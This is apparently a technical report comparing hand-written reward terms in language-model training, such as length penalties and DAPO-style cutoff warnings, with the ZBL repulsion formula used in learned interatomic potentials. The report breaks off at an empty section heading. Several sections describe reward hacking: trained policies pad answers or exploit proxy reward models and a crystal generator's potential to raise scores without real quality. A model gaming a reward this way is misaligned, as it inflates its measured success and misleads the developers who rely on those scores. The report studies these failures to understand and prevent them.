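# Hand-written reward terms in language-model training, compared with fixed short-range repulsion in learned interatomic potentials

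## Learned potentials, reward models and the errors they share

Researchers who simulate materials and those who train language models both fit a function to data and then use it to guide a computation. In materials simulation, the function is a *learned potential*, which predicts the energy of a set of atoms. In language-model training, it is a *reward model*, which gives each response a score meant to track what people prefer. Researchers in both fields also add hand-written parts, such as a formula that pushes atoms apart when they come very close or a rule that lowers a response's score for its length. The comparison between these hand-written parts is this report's own and draws on two literatures that developed separately.

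### Fitting an energy

*A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) defines a learned potential as a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy. The force on each atom is usually calculated as the negative gradient of that energy with respect to the atom's position.

The training data nearly always come from quantum-mechanical calculations, mostly with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method. DFT is accurate but slow, because its computing time rises with the cube of the number of electrons. Developers therefore run it on many small structures and adjust the potential until its energies, forces and stresses match the DFT values. The remaining energy error is typically a few thousandths to a few hundredths of an electronvolt (eV) per atom. Older potentials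 used a rigid formula with a few adjustable numbers, whereas a learned potential uses a flexible function, often a neural network, that can fit almost any energy surface but has to get its shape from data.

Interatomic potentials are used mainly for *molecular dynamics*, in which a program computes the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and repeats, often millions of times. At a fixed temperature $T$, a long simulation visits a configuration $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-E(x)/kT)$, where $E$ is the energy and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, so low-energy configurations dominate. A related procedure, relaxation, moves the atoms downhill in energy until the forces vanish at a minimum of the energy surface.

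### Fitting a preference

The *policy* is the language model under training. To build a reward model for it, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)]\right)}$$

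If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one scores 1 higher, the annotator has a 73 per cent chance of picking it, and a lead of 3 raises that to 95 per cent. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice provides only one bit of information, whereas a single DFT calculation in materials science can provide an energy, plus three force components for every atom.

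In reinforcement learning, the policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt. It weights response $i$ by its group-relative advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as $\hat A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$. Developers usually also penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved.

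### Low energy and high reward

Developers fit learned potentials and reward models where data are plentiful, then use them in a process that moves toward low energy or high reward. If a potential underestimates the energy somewhere, or a reward model overestimates the reward, the process tends to end up there.

In one setting the correspondence is close to exact. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, used a learned potential as the reward model for a program that generates crystals. They maximised the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible policy for that objective is

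$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{Z}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Put $r=-E$ and $\tau=kT$, and the exponential is the one that governs molecular dynamics. Cao and Wang make the same link, reading the two parts of their objective as an expected energy and an entropy.

Because of the exponential, a modest error can also greatly distort the distribution. At room temperature $kT$ is about 0.026 eV, so if the potential underestimates a configuration's energy by 0.26 eV, that configuration appears $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times too often relative to the rest. With Cao and Wang's $\tau$ of 0.1, overestimating the reward by 1 eV per atom has the same effect on the ideal policy.

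| | Atoms | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function | learned potential | reward model |
| Labels | energies and forces from quantum mechanics | human choices between two responses |
| Favoured direction | low energy | high reward |
| Search process | molecular dynamics, relaxation | reinforcement learning, picking the best of many samples |
| Result of a bad fit | false energy minimum | reward hack |

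*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward stands for.

The search processes differ because a policy learns from what it finds and a simulation does not. Newton's equations stay the same after the atoms fall into a false minimum, so the next simulation is no more likely to find it. But when a policy produces a response with an undeserved high score, the update makes similar responses more probable in the next batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking and the policy's shifting distribution as central concerns for this reason.

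### False minima

A flexible function is only weakly constrained away from its training data. *Regularity Priors for the Linear Atomic Cluster Expansion* (Darby, Morrow and colleagues, 2026) describes "holes" in learned energy surfaces, where the predicted energy drops by hundreds to thousands of electronvolts per atom and the simulated system explodes. For comparison, a chemical bond has an energy of a few electronvolts. Recent potentials trained on enormous datasets are far more stable, but the paper still reports occasional holes in odd configurations, and more often under extreme compression, where reference calculations remain scarce.

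Whether a hole in a learned potential does harm depends on how the simulation moves the atoms. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) reports relaxed structures in which a few atoms sat only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, which is unphysically close for lead. The same potential caused no such problem in broad statistical sampling, because the holes were too small for random motion to find. An outside force can also push atoms into configurations that the potential fits badly. In *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials*, Tan and Wood (2026) simulated repeated loading of a tiny crack with a learned potential and an older physics-based one. The two agreed on many properties near equilibrium, but the learned potential predicted far more plastic deformation. They differed most at energies well above those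 heat alone would reach.

Learned potentials can also be wrong close to ordinary structures. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested three released potentials around relaxed crystal structures. They checked whether the energy curves upward in a given direction, which makes the structure stable against a small push that way, or downward, which makes it unstable. When two models predicted "stable" and the third disagreed, DFT matched the majority in 55 of 57 cases. When the majority predicted "unstable", DFT matched it in 5 of 56. Liu and colleagues then used DFT to relax ten minima that the models had produced, and nine fell back into known structures. The sample is selective, and a fourth potential avoided all three of the false instabilities they tried it on. Still, the result counts against using agreement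 between models as a safety check. Hand-written repulsion does not address these errors either, because the false minima lie a small displacement away from ordinary structures and the repulsion formula only affects atoms that nearly collide.

Good average accuracy is weak evidence that a learned potential or a reward model will work well in use. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that a potential can have tiny prediction errors even when a simulation using it samples almost entirely the wrong states. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) finds that reward models' scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained against them.

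### How true quality falls while the score rises

The standard measurement for language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' scores under the gold model.

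They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one; the alternative was reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. The proxy score keeps climbing, roughly in a straight line in $d$. The gold score climbs at first, flattens and then falls. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it at $n=60{,}000$, where it held.

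Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score began to fall later. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspect this finding depends on their training settings.

They attribute the fall to optimisation carrying the responses out of the region where the proxy had data. If longer answers were better throughout the training set, a proxy can learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops being true. This is the same kind of failure as a hole in a learned potential under compression. Another kind of failure occurs if annotators prefer answers that only look good, which no proxy fitted to their choices would reveal. The experiment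 leaves this out because its gold model is correct by definition.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. For their smallest proxies, they could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but both grow slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by about 40 per cent, so collecting more comparisons of the ordinary kind is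 an inefficient way to repair a reward model.

### What people add by hand

A *fixed term* is a part of an energy or reward function that people write by hand rather than fit to the model's training data. The example from materials science is the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) repulsion, a formula for the energy of two atoms at very short distance. In language-model training, the usual fixed terms are length penalties, format checks, programs that compare an answer with a reference, and written rules that another model applies.

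Physical knowledge can also come from pretraining, which adds no fixed term. Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining*, first train a potential on energies from a simple physical model and then continue training it on quantum-mechanical data. This makes simulations more stable, but the second round of training can change anything the potential learned in the first.

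Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a crystal generator with GRPO, using a learned potential to reward stable structures. They measured stability against the convex hull, the energy of the most stable known combination of competing materials. When the reward for stability had no bound, the generator hacked the reward by moving to compositions that the potential wrongly places far below the hull, in chemical systems with almost no known competitors.

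Another exploit fits the comparison less well. The policy learned to repack single elements into new crystal cells, and these made up 53.5 per cent of the structures that the benchmark counted as metastable, unique and novel. The reward did not account for the fact that a new packing of magnesium is not a relevant new material. The potential was not badly wrong about these structures, and a better fit to the energies would not have corrected the reward's omission.

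Prakash and colleagues closed both gaps with fixed terms. Any structure that is more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull or made of one element now receives the penalty score. Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the share of generated structures that passed the benchmark from 13.4 to 45.5 per cent, and the potential's results matched DFT for 63 of the 67 structures they checked. But they added every term and guard after the policy had exploited an earlier version of the reward, much as language-model developers write new penalties in the middle of a training run.

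Developers could add short-range repulsion to a learned potential without first seeing it fail. Darby and colleagues explain that the energy must rise steeply when two atoms come close, because their electrons resist overlapping and, closer still, their nuclei repel each other. This holds for any material and any dataset, and it covers a region where training calculations are rare. A reward for language has no physics behind it, so it is an open question which human preferences hold generally enough for people to write them down in advance where the data do not teach them.

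## The repulsion formula, its accuracy and what it prevents

The usual formula for keeping atoms apart is much older than learned potentials. Ziegler, Biersack and Littmark published it in 1985 to calculate how far a fast ion travels into a solid before it stops, which matters for building reactors and implanting ions into silicon chips. *Repulsive interatomic potentials calculated at three levels of theory* (Nordlund, Lehtola and Hobler, 2025) describes it as still the most widely used repulsive potential. Developers of learned potentials use it for the simpler purpose of stopping atoms in ordinary simulations from collapsing onto one another.

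### Coulomb's law with screening

Two bare nuclei repel each other with an energy proportional to the product of their charges divided by the distance between them. This is Coulomb's law. In an atom, electrons surround the nucleus and partly cancel its charge, so two atoms repel each other less than their bare nuclei would. The ZBL repulsion accounts for this by multiplying Coulomb's law by a *screening function* $\phi$, the fraction of the bare repulsion that remains at a given distance. LAMMPS's *pair_style zbl command*, a page in the manual of a widely used simulation program, gives the formula as

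$$E(r) = \frac{e^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0}\,\frac{Z_1 Z_2}{r}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{r}{a}\right), \qquad a = \frac{0.4685\ \text{Å}}{Z_1^{0.23}+Z_2^{0.23}}$$

$$\phi(x) = 0.18175\,e^{-3.1998x} + 0.50986\,e^{-0.94229x} + 0.28022\,e^{-0.4029x} + 0.02817\,e^{-0.20162x}$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the atomic numbers, $r$ is the distance between the nuclei and the constant $e^2/4\pi\epsilon_0$ is 14.4 eV·Å. The four coefficients in $\phi$ add up to 1, so at vanishing distance the formula becomes Coulomb's law for bare nuclei. As the atoms move apart, the exponentials die away one after another and the repulsion fades. Niels Bohr had proposed a single exponential, but one exponential cannot follow the screening over distances that span several orders of magnitude.

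The screening length $a$ sets the distance scale and shrinks slowly as atoms get heavier. A lead nucleus has 27 times the charge of a lithium nucleus, yet $a$ falls only from 0.18 Å for a lithium pair to 0.085 Å for a lead pair. Ziegler, Biersack and Littmark assumed that every pair of elements has the same screening curve once distance is expressed in units of $a$. The formula therefore needs only two atomic numbers and a distance, with no information about the material, how the atoms are bonded or how many neighbours they have.

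Nordlund and colleagues explain why the formula can leave out neighbouring atoms at close range, even though the energy of an ordinary solid depends heavily on them. In a violent collision, two nuclei come within 0.5 Å of each other, whereas neighbouring atoms in a solid normally sit 2 to 3 Å apart. A third atom has practically no chance of being that close at the same moment, so the collision involves only two atoms.

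For two lithium atoms, $Z$ is 3 and $a$ is 0.182 Å, which gives these energies:

| Distance (Å) | Bare Coulomb energy (eV) | Fraction left after screening | ZBL energy (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 72 | 0.009 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 144 | 0.053 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 0.147 | 38 |
| 0.15 | 864 | 0.472 | 408 |

At 1200 K, the 7.7 eV of repulsion keeps lithium pairs from reaching a separation of 0.9 Å in any simulation of practical length. $kT$ is 0.10 eV at that temperature, so the factor $\exp(-E/kT)$ makes such pairs about $10^{32}$ times rarer than they would be without the repulsion.

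The formula does not account for chemical bonding, however. At 1.21 Å, the bond length of an oxygen molecule, it gives a repulsion of 11.6 eV, although the real molecule is about 5 eV more stable than two separate oxygen atoms. Simulation programs therefore reduce the term gradually to zero as the distance between atoms increases toward bond length. For example, *Nutmeg and SPICE* (Eastman, Pritchard and colleagues, 2024) makes it reach zero at the sum of the two atoms' covalent radii, roughly the length of a bond.

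A fixed term's *region of application* is the set of inputs on which developers want it to decide the outcome. For the ZBL repulsion, this is every pair of atoms much closer together than a bond length. A program can recognise such a pair without any judgement by measuring one distance, and that distance cannot be faked.

### Why the data leave this region empty

Eastman and colleagues trained potentials called Nutmeg on about 2 million arrangements of drug-like molecules, peptides and water. None of those arrangements contains overlapping atoms, so a model fitted to them cannot learn that overlapping atoms have an enormous energy, and it could just as easily predict a very low one.

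The high energies that make the region of overlapping atoms dangerous also explain why training data rarely cover it. Developers collect most training structures by running simulations or slightly disturbing stable structures, and both methods avoid such energies. Collecting more data the same way does little to help, because a correct simulation would still avoid overlapping atoms.

Developers first combined learned potentials with the ZBL repulsion to simulate radiation damage in metals such as aluminium and tungsten. Fast particles drive nuclei together in these metals, and the developers needed the energies of those collisions. Nobody wants to study such collisions in a battery material at ordinary temperatures, so a formula for them is less obviously useful there.

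### Lithium clusters in a solid electrolyte

Yan, Fan and Zhu (2025), in *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials*, tested this on Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂ (LLZO), a ceramic that could replace the liquid electrolyte in batteries. Lithium ions move quickly through LLZO and occupy its sites in a disordered way, so a long simulation brings them into many different arrangements.

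Yan and colleagues already had a well-tested potential for LLZO, fitted to 2,024 structures, and used it as the reference model. They then built a control model by *active learning*, the standard way to extend a dataset. In each round, developers run simulations with the current model, pick out the structures that differ most from those in the training set, label them and retrain. After 13 rounds the control model had 802 training structures. Yan and colleagues labelled all of them with the reference model and ran no new quantum-mechanical calculations. Their experiment therefore shows how well a new potential can recover the reference model's behaviour, but does not independently check it against quantum mechanics.

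The control model had an energy error of 0.22 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on its training data, compared with 0.74 for the reference model on its own data, probably because labels from a smooth model contain less noise than DFT results. In a simulation of 12,288 atoms, the control model also reproduced the crystal's change of structure on heating. But above 900 K, lithium ions began to appear about 0.65 Å and even 0.13 Å apart. On cooling, the crystal changed back at about 740 K, compared with 880 K in the reference model.

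To find the cause, Yan and colleagues calculated the energy of two lithium atoms in an otherwise empty box. In the control model, the energy rose as the atoms approached each other, until they were 1.32 Å apart. At shorter distances it fell, with minima near 0.7 and 0.15 Å. At 0.15 Å, the ZBL repulsion would be 408 eV. No model's training data included isolated pairs, so the curve is a diagnostic and should not be compared with experiment. But the ions in the simulation gathered at almost exactly these two distances, which is strong evidence that the minima caused the gathering.

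Active learning slowly improved the curve. Over the 13 rounds, the energy barrier that kept the two atoms apart rose from 1.31 to 2.05 eV, and the distance at which they began to attract each other shrank from 1.51 to 1.32 Å. If the barrier inside the crystal was similar, the extra 0.74 eV made a crossing about 1,300 times rarer at 1200 K. This was still not enough, because thousands of ions could cross at any moment in a large simulation. Yan and colleagues point out that one nanosecond in their large cell provides as much sampling as 64 nanoseconds in a single unit cell. To catch the same rare events during training, a developer would have to run the 64-nanosecond simulation and search about 6.4 million saved frames.

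They then retrained the model on the same 802 structures with the ZBL repulsion added, at full strength below 0.9 Å and fading to nothing at 1.8 Å. The clusters disappeared, and the crystal changed structure at about 900 K on heating and 880 K on cooling, as in the reference model. The measure of lithium diffusion at 1000 K was 0.572 Å² per picosecond, compared with 0.575 for the reference. The training structures and the type of model were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the repulsion caused the improvement.

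The formula also prevented unphysical structures during active learning. Yan and colleagues ran three rounds with and without it, raising the temperature quickly from one round to the next. In the first round, at 100 to 400 K, neither version produced clusters. Without the formula, 19.9 per cent of the structures were unphysical in the second round and 57.9 per cent in the third, which went up to 1200 K. With the formula, no structures were unphysical in any round. The resulting model needed only 207 training structures to reproduce the structural change and the diffusion.

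Yan and colleagues describe this as a reduction from 13 rounds to 3. The two campaigns followed different schedules, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but the fast schedule was clearly unusable without the formula. The researchers also trained a model with the formula on just 25 structures and got nearly the same diffusion. That result understates how much data the method needs, because they selected the 25 from the 802 that the earlier campaign had produced, and a developer starting from nothing would not know which 25 to calculate.

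In the reference model, too, two lithium atoms began to attract each other at short range, below 1.15 Å. Its training data had included compressed structures, but the attraction still began only 0.17 Å closer in than in the control model. Yan and colleagues warn that the reference model might also produce clusters in hotter or longer simulations. Because it labelled the control model's data, the labels for any structures with lithium atoms closer than 1.15 Å would have wrongly included this attraction. The control model could not have learned proper repulsion at those distances from such labels, however many rounds it went through. The ZBL repulsion avoids this problem because it does not depend on the labels.

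### How accurate the formula is

Nordlund and colleagues tested the accuracy of the ZBL repulsion formula for every pair of elements whose atomic numbers add up to 36 or less. They calculated each pair's repulsion with second-order Møller–Plesset perturbation theory (MP2), a quantum-chemical method that lets the electrons rearrange as the nuclei approach. For each pair, they then averaged the relative difference between the formula and MP2 over all distances at which the energy exceeds a given threshold.

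| Energies included | ZBL, average difference | ZBL, root mean square | New fits for each pair, root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 eV | 0.6% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| above 30 eV | 5.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| above 10 eV | 15% | 23% | 3.9% |

The average error of 0.6 per cent is small partly because overestimates for some pairs cancel underestimates for others. The root mean square error of 7.2 per cent is a better guide to the error for a typical pair. Each row includes all the energies in the rows above it, so the error between 10 and 30 eV must be larger, on average, than the 15 per cent in the last row.

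These errors arise because Ziegler, Biersack and Littmark kept each atom's electron cloud fixed in shape and added the two clouds together where they overlapped. Real electrons rearrange as atoms approach each other. If two silicon nuclei could merge, for example, their electrons would have to settle into the arrangement of a nickel atom, which is very different from two overlapping silicon clouds. The approximation matters little at the shortest distances, where the repulsion between the nuclei dominates. At larger distances it matters more, because fixed clouds cannot form a chemical bond. When Nordlund and colleagues repeated the fixed-cloud calculation for silicon, nickel and gold pairs, it gave about 10 eV of repulsion at distances where a proper calculation gave roughly zero.

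Oddly, the universal formula is closer to MP2 than the fixed-cloud calculations for individual pairs that it summarises, which differ from MP2 by 8.4 per cent on average above 100 eV and by 26 per cent above 10 eV. Some of the formula's accuracy is probably luck, with errors cancelling in the averaging.

The formula gives the right sign and roughly the right value at close range. Near bonding distances, where the energy is only a few electronvolts (eV), even the sign can be wrong. Nordlund and colleagues put the formula's lower limit at around 10 eV, well above the 1 or 2 eV of a typical bond.

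### When an approximate wall is good enough

For the lithium pair, the ZBL energy reaches 10 eV at about 0.82 Å and 100 eV at about 0.33 Å. Yan and colleagues applied the formula at full strength from 0.9 Å inward. The formula is thus least accurate in the outer part of the repulsive wall, which is the part that turns the ions back.

This hardly matters in their simulation. Suppose the true repulsion at 0.9 Å were 5.9 eV, 23 per cent lower than the formula gives. At 1200 K, it would make a pair at that distance about $10^{25}$ times rarer than without repulsion, whereas the formula makes it $10^{32}$ times rarer. Such a pair will never appear in the simulation in either case, because an ion with ordinary thermal energy turns back before getting that close. The repulsion only has to keep rising as ions approach each other and far exceed the energy of any colliding ion. Yan and colleagues say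 that, for their purpose, the formula's parameters and even its general shape are not particularly critical.

A crude repulsion term also works because it excludes only structures that nobody wants to study, such as LLZO with two lithium ions 0.9 Å apart. Overestimating the repulsion at that distance therefore does no harm. A hand-written reward term can be equally crude only if no good response falls in the region it penalises, which is a demanding condition.

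The exact shape of the repulsion matters more in radiation damage. An ion entering a solid at 10,000 eV has about 100,000 times the thermal energy of an atom at 1200 K, so its close collisions bring it to distances where the repulsion is very strong. The shape of the repulsion determines the angle at which the ion leaves each collision and the energy it loses, and the errors add up over successive collisions. Nordlund and colleagues simulated silicon ions entering a silicon crystal at this energy, in a direction that avoids the open channels between rows of atoms. The average depth was 154 Å with the MP2 repulsion and 162 Å with the ZBL formula. For argon ions entering aluminium at 30,000 eV, the depths were 295 Å with MP2 and 311 Å with ZBL. The ZBL depths are too large by about 5 per cent in both cases.

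Measurements also favour the DFT-based repulsion over the ZBL formula, though less decisively. Across 16 experiments in which other researchers implanted arsenic, boron or phosphorus into silicon, simulations overestimated the average depth by 3.8 per cent with ZBL and 0.5 per cent with the DFT-based repulsion. The scatter was similar, at 6.6 per cent with ZBL and 5.3 per cent with DFT. The simulated depth also depends on the thickness of the oxide layer on the silicon and the spread of the ion beam, and small changes in either can shift it by as much as the choice of repulsion does.

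To replace the universal formula, Nordlund and colleagues fitted a separate screening function to each of the 4,278 pairs of the first 92 elements, using at most three exponentials per pair. The new functions are as easy to evaluate as the old one, and above 30 eV they stay within about 2 per cent of the best available calculations. A developer who needs realistic collisions should probably use them. A small group could calculate the whole set once, for every material, because the problem reduces to one curve per pair of elements, whereas nobody can draw up a complete table of what people prefer in a piece of writing.

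Even an accurate repulsion formula is not always enough to predict how deep ions travel into a crystal. Some ions move along open channels and pass the atoms gently, so their final depth depends partly on interactions at energies below 100 eV, where atoms also attract one another. Nordlund and colleagues simulated hydrogen ions in the widest channel of silicon and found an average depth of 3,212 Å with a potential that included attraction, and 3,310 Å with a purely repulsive fit to the same calculations. The two potentials are almost identical at high energy, so the difference comes from lower energies, where the repulsion formula is not meant to apply, and improving the formula would not remove it.

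### How released potentials behave at short range

General-purpose potentials cover most of the periodic table, and their users rarely check each pair of elements. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark, checks pairs of identical atoms. It places the two atoms in an empty box and varies the distance between them in steps of 0.01 Å. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between distance and energy over the range where the atoms should repel. A value of −1 means the energy rises at every step as the atoms approach, and a dip in energy moves the value toward zero.

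A companion test squeezes and stretches 1,000 crystals without letting the atoms relax, and calculates the same correlation between volume and energy under compression. The two tests rank the potentials very differently:

| Potential | Isolated pairs | Compressed crystals |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA | −0.997 | −0.998 |
| MACE-MP (medium) | −0.997 | −0.944 |
| MatterSim | −0.980 | −0.998 |
| ORBv2 | −0.883 | −0.998 |
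| eSEN | −0.692 | −0.998 |

The potential eSEN ties for the best result on compressed crystals but does badly on isolated pairs of atoms. *MLIP Arena* suggests that errors in the interactions between individual atoms may cancel in a crystal, where every atom has many neighbours. If so, a good score on crystals is weak evidence that a potential handles collisions between two atoms correctly.

MACE-MP has the opposite problem, and the ZBL repulsion would probably not solve it. The test's strongest compression shortens each edge of the crystal by 20 per cent, so atoms that were 2.5 Å apart end up 2 Å apart. For most elements, that is still too far for a short-range repulsion to have much effect. A learned potential can have holes between its training data and the region the formula covers.

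The pair test does not cover separations shorter than nine-tenths of an atom's covalent radius, which is about 1.15 Å for lithium. The reference model of Yan and colleagues begins to go wrong at that distance, so the test would have missed nearly all of the hole in its energy. It would have caught the control model's falling energy at separations below 1.32 Å.

*MLIP Arena* also tested the potentials at extreme pressure, in 80 simulations of random mixtures. Each simulation lasted 10 picoseconds, while the temperature rose from 300 to 3,000 K and the pressure from zero to 500 gigapascals, which is higher than at the centre of the Earth. A simulation step counted as valid if the atoms were still there and had a finite energy, which is a lenient standard. ORBv2, the fastest potential in the comparison, could not sustain the highest pressures, and neither could many earlier models. *MLIP Arena*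 attributes this to the lack of a built-in repulsion between atomic cores.

This explanation is plausible, but the test does not isolate it, because ORBv2 differs from the other models in more than one way. In particular, it predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so a simulation can gain or lose energy for no physical reason. The LLZO experiment is better evidence for the formula, since Yan and colleagues compared models with and without it on the same data. The pressure test shows that the problem is not confined to one material or to small training sets.

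### Supplying the missing data

Developers can also fill the gap with data. The 13 rounds of active learning on LLZO were a weak version of this, because they relied on close pairs turning up by chance. It is quicker to place two atoms close together on purpose and calculate the energy.

*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of potentials from Meta. The first versions were trained on 459 million structures of molecules, crystals, catalysts and other materials, but they sometimes behaved unphysically for isolated pairs of atoms, with large swings in energy beyond the bonding distance. For version 1.2, which Meta added in March 2026, Wood and colleagues changed the numerical precision, the model's internal structure and the mix of training data. They then trained two copies that differed only in whether the training data included calculations on pairs of atoms.

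The energy curves for pairs were already smooth without those calculations. So a learned potential can lose its visible defects without a repulsion formula or data on isolated pairs, at least when it is trained on hundreds of millions of other structures. The cause is unclear because Wood and colleagues had changed so many things at once.

The smooth curves looked reasonable but were inaccurate. With the calculation settings used for materials, the average energy error was 0.129 eV, and adding the data on pairs cut it to 0.038 eV. With the settings for molecules, it fell from 2.4 to 0.06 eV. An error of 2.4 eV is more than the energy of many chemical bonds. It might be tolerable in a simulation that only has to avoid collapse, but not in one that has to predict whether two atoms form a bond. The pair data help with that prediction in a way the ZBL repulsion cannot, because they also cover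 the distances at which atoms attract each other.

Adding training data is a less certain remedy at the shortest distances, where the standard calculations for materials become unreliable. To save time, these calculations treat the innermost electrons of each atom as frozen. *MLIP Arena* explains that this approximation breaks down when two atoms come so close that their inner electrons overlap. A developer who ran these calculations on ever closer atoms would eventually train the potential on wrong answers. Nordlund and colleagues avoid this by using methods that include all the electrons. They also argue that the training set does not need extremely close pairs, because separate calculations on two atoms already supply the repulsion.

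However many close pairs a developer adds to the training data, a flexible model can still predict anything at distances shorter than the closest pair. The repulsion formula keeps rising all the way to zero distance. As long as the learned part of the potential does not fall faster than the formula rises, atoms repel each other throughout this region, including at distances for which nobody has run a calculation.

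## Length penalties

A length penalty is the hand-written reward term that looks most like the repulsion formula. It depends only on the number of *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), which a program can count exactly, just as a simulation program can measure the distance between two atoms. But while two nuclei repel each other at close range in every material, nobody knows in general how long a good answer should be. Developers who want to penalise length therefore need a standard from somewhere else, and the formulas below differ mainly in where they get it.

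### Why longer responses score higher

A reward model trained on pairs in which the longer response was usually better can come to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that, in the three settings it studied, most of the rise in reward during reinforcement learning came from longer responses. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models.

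A *judge model*, a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, tends to favour length too. One reason is that many criteria concern omissions. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to check step-by-step instructions for critical failures, which are mistakes or gaps that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. One recipe for glazed nuts failed because it left out the cooking times and did not say when to take the lid off. Filling such gaps takes more words, and surplus words rarely cause a critical failure. A policy that keeps adding text can therefore raise its score a lot with little risk of lowering it, even if most of the text is useless.

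The training algorithm itself can introduce a length bias. The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by that response's length. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer is therefore discouraged only a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer, so long mistakes persist more easily than short ones. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model, avoids this by dividing by the total length of all the responses in the group. This correction needs no length penalty because the bias doesn't come from the reward.

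### A slope before the cutoff

Developers cap the length of responses during training because long ones take up memory and computing time. A response that reaches the cap is cut off. In Mistral's training, a response without a final answer in the required form gets zero reward, however good its reasoning. The reward therefore drops suddenly at the cap. Without a length penalty, a correct response just under the cap would score as well as a much shorter one, so the policy would get no signal that it was close to the drop.

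Mistral's developers left the drop in place but added a warning before it, a small penalty that grows as a response nears the cap. They took the idea from DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] -0.1\cdot\dfrac{|y| - l_{\max} + l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}}, & l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le l_{\max} \\[4pt] -0.1, & |y| > l_{\max} \end{cases}$$

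Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $l_{\max}$ is the cap and $l_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of a warning zone below the cap. Suppose the cap is 20,000 tokens and the zone is 4,000 tokens wide. A response of 19,000 tokens is three-quarters of the way through the zone and loses 0.075. In *Magistral*, a correct answer in the right format earns 1.0 and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. The long correct response still gets 0.925, and the penalty can never make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one.

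This formula relies on almost no assumptions about what readers prefer. It measures length against a limit that the developers set for their own computers, and below the warning zone it treats responses of 2,000 and 12,000 tokens the same. This makes it safe, but it does not discourage ordinary padding.

Even a penalty of a few hundredths can have a large effect in standard GRPO. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and one loses 0.075 for its length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here comes entirely from the penalty. The long response therefore gets an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the eight, and halving the penalty would not change this. Mistral's developers subtract the group's mean but rescale over a larger batch, where most of the variation comes from differences between right and wrong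 answers, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

### A band around a reference length

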